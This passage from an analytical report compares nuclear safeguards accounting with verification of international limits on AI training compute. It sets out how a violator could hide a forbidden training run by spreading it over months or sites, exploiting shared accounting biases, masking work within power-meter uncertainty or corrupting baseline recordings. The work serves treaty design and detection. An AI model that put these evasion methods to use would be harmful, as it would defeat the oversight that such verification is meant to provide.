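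Instruments in most plants do not measure plutonium directly, so a thief could also deceive them by replacing plutonium solution with another liquid of the same density. At a plant that handles about 50 kg of plutonium a day, the concentrations could be back to normal before the next monthly measurement. The data also belong to the operator, and in 2015 international inspectors had no agreed way to confirm that such data were genuine. Nobody was yet using process monitoring to meet numerical targets for detection probability.

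Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, simulated a plant that links the alarms from material balances to administrative checks and to the barriers and sensors that guard the building. They concluded that linking these systems could greatly improve the detection of both abrupt and protracted diversion. However, current plants lack many of the plutonium measurements used in the model.

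Machine-learning methods could combine many sources of data. Burr and colleagues discuss several of these methods, including support vector machines, which learn a boundary between normal and suspicious records. The methods need examples of diversion, which analysts have to simulate. Burr and colleagues accept that nobody can anticipate every scenario, but they think it reasonable to tune the system to the most important ones. They claim only that an alarm would be more likely during a credible diversion that nobody has listed than when there is no diversion.

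## Which pattern have real losses of nuclear material followed?

Three well-documented losses of plutonium or highly enriched uranium were gradual. An engineer in Russia stole uranium a few dozen grams at a time, a cracked pipe in Britain leaked for months, and plutonium collected for years in the equipment and waste of two Japanese plants. Sudden thefts have also happened. The clearest examples involved fuel rods, which a guard can count. None of these cases was a diversion by a state, so they only partly test the theory.

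### A theft within the tolerated losses

Between May and September 1992, an engineer named Yuri Smirnov stole about 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, near Moscow. He said in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, that investigators had put the total at 1,538 grams. In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp counts 25 to 30 removals, or an average of 50 to 60 grams each.

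The laboratory tolerated processing losses of about 3% of its uranium. Smirnov weighed the uranium and kept the accounts, so he knew how much could disappear without attracting attention. Camp writes that Smirnov took only 1% of the facility's material. The tolerated loss would then have been about 4.5 kg, three times what he stole.

The accounts never showed that anything was missing. Police found the uranium by chance on 9 October 1992, about five months after the thefts began. They had come to Podolsk railway station to arrest some of Smirnov's neighbours for stealing batteries, and he was standing with them.

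Camp thinks colleagues would probably have noticed a large, sudden theft. But adding up the balances might not have caught Smirnov's slow one. He said he could take about 1% a month by working neatly and wasting less, so the theft replaced an ordinary loss that the accounts already allowed for. If theft and waste together stayed at the usual 3%, the average balance did not change, and no statistical test on the balances could have detected the theft. An inspector would have had to measure the waste instead of assuming a percentage.

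The amount was also less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium, so a system that only just met the agency's detection goals could still have missed it.

*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists this theft among 18 incidents from 1991 to 2001 that involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium and had a known or suspected link to the former Soviet Union. The date of the theft is unknown for 13 of them, so nobody can say whether the material was taken all at once or gradually. Two of the dated thefts were sudden, with thieves taking naval reactor fuel from two Russian sites in 1993, each on a single day. Security forces recovered the fuel from one site the same day. The fuel from the other was discovered about seven months later, when a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer.

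Only one of the 18 losses clearly came to light through an inventory check. In 1997, Russian inspectors returned to an abandoned institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, and could not find about 2 kg of highly enriched uranium that its records had listed in 1992. Most of the other cases surfaced through undercover purchases, tips, border checks or unrelated police work.

A list like this cannot show how common each pattern is, because it leaves out every theft that nobody noticed. A slow theft that stays within measurement error is especially likely to be missing. Potter and Sokova think it highly probable that the true number of cases is much larger and that the known ones are unrepresentative. Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford, quoted in CISAC's *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, found that insiders committed or helped with every nuclear theft whose circumstances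 are known. In the remaining cases, they wrote, someone stole bulk material without anyone noticing it was missing.

### A leak that the accounts revealed

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England accidentally lost far more material. Between the summer of 2004 and April 2005, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved spent fuel leaked from a cracked pipe onto the floor of a sealed cell. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* (Livens and Bodel) reports that the leaked liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities of plutonium. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 190 kg of plutonium. The liquid never left the building, and the operator recovered it.

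The loss was gradual at first and then sped up. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, describe a small leak that began in mid to late 2004 and became much larger in early 2005, when the pipe broke completely.

The broken pipe fed one of the two tanks where the plant first measures its dissolved plutonium. The balances for later stages start from that measurement, so they could not show an earlier loss. The leak could appear only in the shipper-receiver difference, which is the gap between the amount the fuel should contain according to reactor records and the amount measured in the tanks.

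THORP calculated this difference after each campaign, a run of fuel from one customer, and normally expected it to stay within 0.45% either way. Nuclear Engineering International reported the figures from the operator's board of inquiry:

| Campaign | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 3 August 2004 | 0.59%, around August 2004 | 3.9%, on 13 April 2005 |
| 9 September 2004 to 29 January 2005 | 3%, on 17 March 2005 | An independent check confirmed 3% |
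| 31 January to 25 February 2005 | No significant loss, by 22 March 2005 | 9%, on 14 April 2005 |

The first result was outside the normal range, so a single-balance test had in effect given an alarm about eight months before anyone found the leak. The excess was small, and the plant kept running. When the 3% result arrived in March, staff suspected a mistake in the complex calculations, and the plant again kept running. Managers learned of the problem only after the third high figure. A camera inspection then found the liquid on 20 April, 34 days after the first clear warning.

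A better statistical test could have removed only part of this delay. The second campaign lasted nearly five months, and its result came out 47 days after it ended. More frequent balances and faster calculations would have shortened these waits, but they would not have changed the minds of the staff, who told the board of inquiry they had believed that losses on this scale had to be a paperwork error.

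A violator who wanted one significant quantity would also have left a much fainter trace than the leak, which nobody was trying to keep small. Taking 8 kg in the same pattern as the 160 kg leak would have added only about 0.2%, 0.15% and 0.45% to the three differences. The first two are well inside the normal range and the third is at its edge.

### Years of discrepancies at Tokai

The accounts at two plants in Tokai, Japan, showed shortfalls that took years to explain. One of the plants, which makes reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides, started up in 1988. By 1994 its accounts were short by about 69 kg of plutonium, an average of roughly 1 kg a month. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that Japanese officials said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it.

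The operator could measure this hold-up without opening the equipment, but Kuperman and colleagues put the overall uncertainty at about 15%. For 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, so the measurements could not prove that all the missing plutonium was in the glove boxes, even if it was. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and remove the plutonium. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. It then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 the operator announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg, which could still be more than one significant quantity.

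The long delay came after the running total had shown the shortfall, while the operator and the inspectors disagreed about how to explain it.

Hold-up can also be larger than a plant's operator estimates. When a similar plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. By October 2009, workers had collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

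The other Tokai plant reprocesses spent fuel. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant's shipper-receiver difference had reached 206 kg of plutonium. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry, explains that this total built up between 1977 and September 2002. On average, the plant received about 8 kg less plutonium a year than reactor calculations predicted, or about one significant quantity a year.

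About two months later, the ministry reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to plutonium stuck to the fuel's metal casings. Kuperman and colleagues questioned how the ministry could reach such precise figures when the plutonium in waste and casings is so hard to measure. The ministry said there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium from the plant, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

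The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes of plutonium that the plant had extracted, but random measurement error is unlikely to explain it. If each year's difference had an independent random error of 1%, or about 2.8 kg, the standard deviation of the total over 25 years would be only 14 kg, less than a quarter of the shortfall. An error that repeats from year to year is a likelier explanation. One candidate, according to the ministry's report, is errors in the computer codes that estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced. A steady theft of 2.4 kg a year would leave the same total, so the total alone cannot distinguish theft from a repeated error.

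The IAEA said in January 2003 that it remained confident nobody had diverted material from the plant, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had inspected the plant since 1977, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan to sample the liquid waste in the storage tanks. It expected the corrected accounts to match its own verification data. The original accounts were short by 25 significant quantities, so the agency's confidence must have been based on this other evidence.

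### Can other safeguards make up for weak accounts?

Marvin Miller argued in 1990 that accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's detection goals at large plants. For the reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho, he assumed an uncertainty of 1% and one physical inventory a year. He estimated that a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could detect it from the accounts with 95% probability. This is close to the 264 kg in the earlier example, which used rounder figures.

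According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, the IAEA had already acknowledged that it could not meet the goal in practice and had adopted a weaker target based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. Miller thought the original goals should remain the standard for judging safeguards, partly because they would also push national authorities to guard against theft by insiders.

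Miller named several improvements that could change this conclusion. One was smaller measurement error, but in 2001 the IAEA still listed an expected uncertainty of 1%. Another was better measurement of plutonium in waste, but newer instruments still performed poorly on impure material.

Miller also proposed near-real-time accountancy with weekly balances. He calculated that weekly physical inventories could detect the abrupt diversion of one significant quantity, but a large plant needs about a week to take such an inventory, so weekly balances would have to rely on estimates. Miller hoped weekly balances would also improve detection of protracted diversion. They can for some loss patterns, but Zerrweck had already proved that they do not improve the guarantee against the worst pattern.

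Shirley Johnson, who used to lead the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, accepted much of this. In 2006 she acknowledged that even an uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% would leave the system far from its goal. At 0.7%, the standard deviation for a year's 8,000 kg of plutonium would be 56 kg, and a loss would have to reach about 185 kg to have a 95% chance of being detected. In 2009 she wrote that the IAEA therefore needs "added assurance by additional measures", many of which inspectors could carry out during short-notice random inspections.

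Additional measures can help because they do not depend on measuring the total accurately. Some reprocessing plants put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and point cameras at the pools where spent fuel arrives. A broken seal is evidence of tampering whether somebody took 8 kg or 80 grams. Process monitoring can also reveal a loss from a single tank.

Kuperman and colleagues doubt that these measures are enough. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover them all. They wrote in 2014 that Johnson's additional measures were not yet in place, and that one of Rokkasho's systems for measuring plutonium in process had an uncertainty of 6%.

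The Luch theft supports the case for additional measures. Smirnov worked alone with the uranium, and nobody checked for it at the exits. Camp thinks a two-person rule and stronger physical security would probably have helped detect the theft or prevented it. But these measures work against an employee who has to hide from colleagues and guards, whereas a state that diverts material from its own plant can give those people orders.

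At THORP, the leak had to be found through material accounting because other checks failed. The plant's safety case assumed that those checks would reveal a leak within days. But the gauge for detecting liquid on the cell floor was stuck, and an August 2004 sample containing 50 grams of uranium per litre did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Burrows and colleagues add that computer records of transfers between tanks showed a growing gap between the volumes sent and received. Operators did not routinely look at these records, and the gap would have been noticeable only once the leak was large.

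These were the operator's own safety checks, so their failure does not prove that a safeguards inspector would have missed the same signs. But Euratom, the European agency that inspected THORP, reportedly had access to process data and ran its own statistical tests, and Kuperman and colleagues write that its inspectors also missed the leak. They add that the operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational" in 2001.

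Inspectors would have a harder task against a state trying to hide a loss than they had at THORP or Tokai, where the operators had no known reason to hide one. The team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards called full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. The IAEA shares its laboratory at the plant with the operator, which Kuperman and colleagues say could allow tampering.

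## Can a forbidden AI training run be stretched over time or split across sites?

A developer can stretch a forbidden training run over time or split it across sites, but both have drawbacks that a plutonium thief does not face. Eight kilograms of plutonium are equally useful to a bomb-maker whether they were stolen in a day or over a year. A training run that lasts for years falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods, and a run split across distant sites needs more computation to produce an equally good model.

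### Two ways to spread the same total

To train an AI model, chips work through a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Speed here means the chips' actual speed, which is below their advertised maximum because they spend some time waiting for data. If the number of chips is unknown, analysts can estimate the total operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training data.

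A run that takes 1,000 chips one month takes 100 chips ten months, if they work equally efficiently. An abrupt violation puts many chips in one place for a short time. A violator can instead spread the run over time, with fewer chips working for longer, or over space, with many small sites working at once. In Avenhaus's proof about the worst loss pattern, months and plant areas are interchangeable, because a missing gram counts the same in any of them. Time and space are not interchangeable in AI training, because sites have to keep exchanging results while they work. Stretching a run over time requires no extra communication, but the technology improves while the run continues.

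### Why thresholds invite splitting

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable AI. MIRI considers such AI a threat to human survival. The draft limits the size of training runs and of unmonitored groups of chips, which it measures in H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip).

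| Activity | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10²² FLOP | Advance report and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Keeping chips together or networked | 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them, including this ban, specify thresholds, and the other three ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

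The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on runs, because a large cluster is hard to hide, whereas an outsider cannot see how many operations a run has used. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A violator using only one unregistered cluster can therefore break the ban only very slowly. If the ban began at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would need 2,000 years to reach that threshold.

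A cluster limit shares the weakness of the single-balance test in nuclear accounting, because it reacts only to a large amount in one place. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* made this objection to proposed US rules that would have required data centres to check the identity of customers renting enough computing for a large run. Anyone who wants to avoid the check can work out from the threshold how small each piece of the run must be. The essay also acknowledged that splitting a run into pieces that small might never be possible.

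The treaty draft forbids governments to break up clusters to escape registration, and forbids anyone to rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. The coalition's technical body could also lower the cluster threshold, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. But a ban on splitting does not help inspectors find a run that someone has split anyway. Rahman (2026) therefore argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that regulators need ways to detect such runs as well as thresholds for clusters.

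### How large have scattered runs become?

Some of the largest AI companies already train models across several data centres. Google trained its first Gemini model at more than one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) attributes the trend to limits on electricity supply, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes networking companies building equipment to link sites in different regions. These sites are enormous, and dedicated fibre-optic cables connect them, so a government can find them easily.

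Small sites linked by the ordinary internet would be harder to find but also harder to train on. In the simplest method, each site holds a copy of the model and sends its changes to the others after every small batch of data. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years. Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer and send compressed updates.

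Several groups have used these methods in the open. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes what it calls the largest such run so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and the run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the amount at which the treaty's ban would begin. The model answered 67% of the questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 66% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it conventionally on almost twice as much text. The new model did slightly worse on some other tests. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes a smaller run in which volunteers, mostly with consumer hardware, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

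For comparison, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) announced an openly documented run that would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months. The note does not describe the run as decentralised, but the plan shows that a team of about ten people can now plan to train well above the proposed limit.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs were about a thousandth the size of the largest centralised ones. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap would close in five to six years. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a decentralised run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, more than 20 times the size of Covenant-72B. Unless a much larger run has taken place since March, growth has slowed.

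### What splitting costs

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and merging them loses some of what each has learned. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a centralised one. That figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model across so many sites. Slow connections and departing participants also reduce the rate at which a run processes training data. The volunteer run that Avraham and colleagues describe processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised system.

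Splitting a training run across sites increases the total computing it needs, whereas a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium in eighty portions still needs only 8 kg. Epoch AI estimates that a developer who splits a run 10,000 ways would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a centralised run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an inspector who could add up all the computing would have a larger violation to find. But splitting saves time. Eight equal sites would still finish in about a fifth of the time one of them would take alone, so a violator in a hurry would rather split a run across sites than stretch it over time.

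### How far can decentralised training grow?

Experts disagree about whether decentralised training could produce a frontier model. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI later concluded in a review that decentralised training is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

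The review bases its estimate of their potential on earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even across all their sites, and that each site would still be too large to hide. This is a good argument about frontier models, but it does not apply to a ban that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run that used twice as much compute as Covenant-72B would reach that level, and a network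 like Folding@home could exceed it twentyfold.

An agreement would also make such a run harder to assemble. Most AI chips would be in monitored facilities, so a violator would have far fewer to use, and a secret project could not openly recruit volunteers as these networks do. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, it is highly unlikely that anyone could keep a scattered run secret.

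Splitting a training run across sites may become easier as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Much of the work is generating attempts, which separate sites can do with little communication. Transformer notes that this could remove the need for the large buildings and cable projects that now make training easy to monitor, though Erdil cautioned that the method is not well understood.

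### Why a run can last too long

Stretching a run avoids the communication problem, but a run can last so long that starting it later would have been better. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated when this happens. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and buys chips at time S. If the computing that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

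e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting increases the first factor, because later chips are better, and reduces the second, because less time remains. The total is largest when its derivative with respect to S is zero, which gives

g × (T − S) − 1 = 0, so T − S = 1/g

Better training methods and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of hardware:

longest worthwhile run = 1 / (g for hardware + g for software + g for spending)

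These are continuous growth rates, so something that triples every year has g = ln 3 = 1.10. Epoch AI now estimates that hardware delivers 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year (g = 0.30) and that better algorithms triple the effective computing from the same hardware each year (g = 1.10). Together the rates add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 14 months.

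A developer with two years until the deadline would achieve more than twice as much by waiting 15 months and training for the remaining 8.6 months as by starting immediately, counting improvements in both chips and methods.

Growth in spending shortens the limit further. The computing used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.35, spending accounts for a factor of about 3.3 (g = 1.18), and the limit falls to 1/2.58 years, or 4.7 months. Epoch AI leaves spending out of its main estimate because a developer with a growing budget can add new chips during a run instead of waiting.

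The same limit applies to a developer who has no deadline but wants to reach a fixed level of capability as early as possible. If the run would take longer than 1/g, waiting a month to start shortens it by more than a month.

Real developers may not reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared the model with past runs. Their lengths fit all of its upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support its account of how developers choose a run's length. A reply published with the post conceded that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but defended a limit of about a year while progress remains fast. Frontier runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around 2027. A state training in secret has no market share to lose, so only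 the technical reasons for waiting apply to it.

### What a restrictive agreement would change

An effective agreement would weaken the technical reasons. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans research into better training methods and allows the coalition to limit chip production. Suppose that software then improves by only 1.2 times a year (g = 0.18), hardware continues to improve at its present rate, and the violator's secret budget does not grow. The longest worthwhile run is then 1/0.48, or about two, years. If the coalition tracks new chips so well that the violator cannot get any, the hardware term is also zero. The growth rates in the last two rows are assumptions, not forecasts.

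| Case | Hardware, per year | Software, per year | Spending, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | ×1.35 | ×3 | ×3.3 | 4.7 months |
| Current rates, chips added during the run | ×1.35 | ×3 | not counted | 8.6 months |
| Restrictive agreement | ×1.35 | ×1.2 | no growth | 2.1 years |
| The same, with no access to newer chips | no growth | ×1.2 | no growth | 5.5 years |

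Two years is also the time that 16 H100s would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At current rates of progress, a violator would gain little by running the largest unregistered cluster for that long, because starting later would give a better result. Under the restrictive agreement, the two-year run would be close to the best plan. The cluster limit therefore discourages a patient violator least when the rest of the agreement is working well.

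Rapid progress in training methods would still leave the inspector with a problem, because it lowers the amount of computing a violator needs. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in two years, and Scher and colleagues note that the cluster threshold would have to shrink at the same pace. Progress may already be faster than that. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, as measured by how well the models predicted text they had not seen in training. Magic's run used roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the computing that went into GPT-3 in 2020 and less than a fifth of the amount at which the ban would begin.

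## Would accounting for computing power catch a slow or scattered training run?

Accounting for computing power could catch a large training run hidden in registered data centres if the errors in the accounts are small and mostly independent. If the same error repeats every month or at every site, a run spread thinly enough across months or sites would probably go undetected. Nobody has published measurements of these errors for a whole data centre, and the first measurements on single chips suggest that power readings alone could miss a lot of hidden computing.

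Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, most AI chips would be in registered data centres. A violator could use a small share of those chips for a forbidden run while the rest do permitted work.

### A balance for computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe compute accounting as a check that declared work explains nearly all the computing a data centre has done. Written like a material balance, this is

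unaccounted computing = total computing done − computing verified as declared work

Like MUF, an honest operator's balance would scatter around zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the operator's task as showing that it has too little unverified chip time left for a violation.

The simplest method that Baker and colleagues outline counts chip-hours. Inspectors measure how long the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter for each server, and subtract the time that the declared work should have taken:

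chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. An operator could hide work by claiming a low figure, so the inspector assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. This assumption can make an honest operator look guilty. If the inspector assumes 40% and the operator achieves 35%, the declared work accounts for only 87.5% of the chip-hours, leaving 12.5% unexplained every month.

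Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even aggregated power data can give an accurate estimate of the computing used. But chips often repeat calculations during training, because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who only pretends to have repeated calculations could use the extra operations for something else.

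Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, and counting chip-hours as accounted for only if the two match. They warn that an operator might squeeze the declared work into fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern.

With any of these methods, inspectors also need to know that the declared work took place. They could re-run randomly chosen segments on chips they trust and compare the results.

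### A hidden run over twelve months

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. In a month of 2.63 million seconds, they do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.63 × 10⁶ = 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The standard deviation of the monthly balance is 1% of this, or 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hidden run needs 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold for the treaty draft's ban. About 5,000 of the chips could do it in two months.

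If the violator does the whole run in one month, that month's balance is 9.5 standard deviations above zero on average. A single-balance test with a 5% false alarm probability for the year raises an alarm above 2.63 standard deviations, so it will almost certainly detect the run.

If the violator spreads the run evenly over twelve months, each balance rises by only 0.79 standard deviations. It then exceeds the limit only when the error is above 2.63 − 0.79 = 1.84, which happens 3.3% of the time. The chance of at least one alarm in the year is

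1 − 0.967¹² = 0.33

A cumulative test does better if the monthly errors are independent. The standard deviation of the yearly total is √12 times the monthly figure, or 3.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the run is 2.75 times as large. The detection probability is therefore

Φ(2.75 − 1.645) = Φ(1.10) = 0.86

Now suppose the 1% is a single unknown bias that stays the same all year, perhaps because the inspector has misjudged how efficiently the chips work. The standard deviation of the total is then twelve times the monthly figure, or 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the hidden run itself. The detection probability falls to

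Φ(0.79 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.85) = 0.20

Even if a constant bias accounts for only a quarter of the variance, as in the earlier plutonium example, the probability is 0.41. A run confined to one month would still be easy to see, because the bias is the same every month and the inspector could compare that month with the other eleven.

An inspector could reduce the bias by measuring the data centre when it is certain that no forbidden work is running, much like the "clean" interval Zerrweck proposed for plutonium plants. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they can record the chips' power use and network activity while the operator runs approved work. If later readings matched these recordings, inspectors would not need access to the code.

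Detecting hidden training from a chip's supply current depends on a clean initial recording of permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on current measurements from permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the initial recording, the detector can miss hidden training later. The detector also raises no alarm on the declared work, so the inspector has no sign that the recording is corrupt.

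### Twelve sites instead of twelve months

The same arithmetic applies to a run split across sites. Suppose the violator has twelve data centres like the one above, with 1.2 million chips in all, and does a twelfth of the run at each within one month. Each site's balance rises by 0.79 standard deviations, so testing the sites separately detects the run with a probability of 0.33. Testing the sum of all twelve balances detects it with a probability of 0.86 if the sites' errors are independent, but 0.20 if all the sites share one bias.

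A split run may be easier to detect than these figures suggest, because splitting increases the computing required. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a run across twelve sites would need about 1.6 times as much computing as a run at one site. Sites with very fast connections could avoid much of this increase by training a single copy of the model together.

| Test | Errors at the sites | No splitting penalty | 1.6 times the computing |
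|---|---|---|---|
| Each site separately | Independent | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Sum of all sites | Independent | 0.86 | above 0.99 |
| Sum of all sites | One shared bias | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Sites could easily share a bias. If they all use the same chip and the inspector has the wrong figure for the energy that chip needs per operation, the error is the same at every site. Comparing the sites would reveal a run concentrated at one of them, but not a run split evenly among all of them. If some sites have larger errors than others, the saddle-point result implies that the violator should do more of the run at those sites.

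Someone has to see all the accounts to add them up, as with the areas of a plutonium plant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate how much computing each customer has used by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and active time. The companies would check the result against the chip-hours they billed, and report to the US export control agency or accredited auditors twice a year. They would probably need to share information with one another, because a customer could avoid a limit by dividing the work among several companies.

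Twice-yearly reports would be slow. A customer who began a one-month training run just after one report would finish it five months before the next.

Adding up the accounts is even harder if the sites belong to different states, which may regard the use of their chips as secret. Harack and colleagues start from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that verification must then cover small data centres as well as large ones.

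### How large are the errors?

The 1% error in the example is probably optimistic for an inspector who has only a power meter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing such an inspector could not rule out. The energy a chip needs for an operation depends on the numbers it is processing and their format. Even when the declared work was restricted to one common format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation.

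An operator can exploit this range by running the declared work on numbers that take little energy to process and using the saved energy for hidden work. The meter then shows a total that an honest operator could also have produced. In the worst case, the hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast.

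This is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the violator at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

The limit falls as the inspector learns more about the chip or can rule out some kinds of hidden work:

| What the inspector knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
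|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The chip's operating speed, and the energy the declared work needs when re-run | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles realistic AI calculations that the team measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, never cold and idle | 0.059 |

All the figures below the first require a trustworthy way to observe the chip's operating speed, which does not yet exist in practice. The second figure also assumes that the inspector's chips use almost the same energy as the operator's.

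If the lowest figure, 5.9%, applied to the whole data centre in the example, a violator could hide about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month and finish the run in seven weeks without drawing more power than honest work might. It is unclear whether the figure would be higher or lower for many chips together, because the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them.

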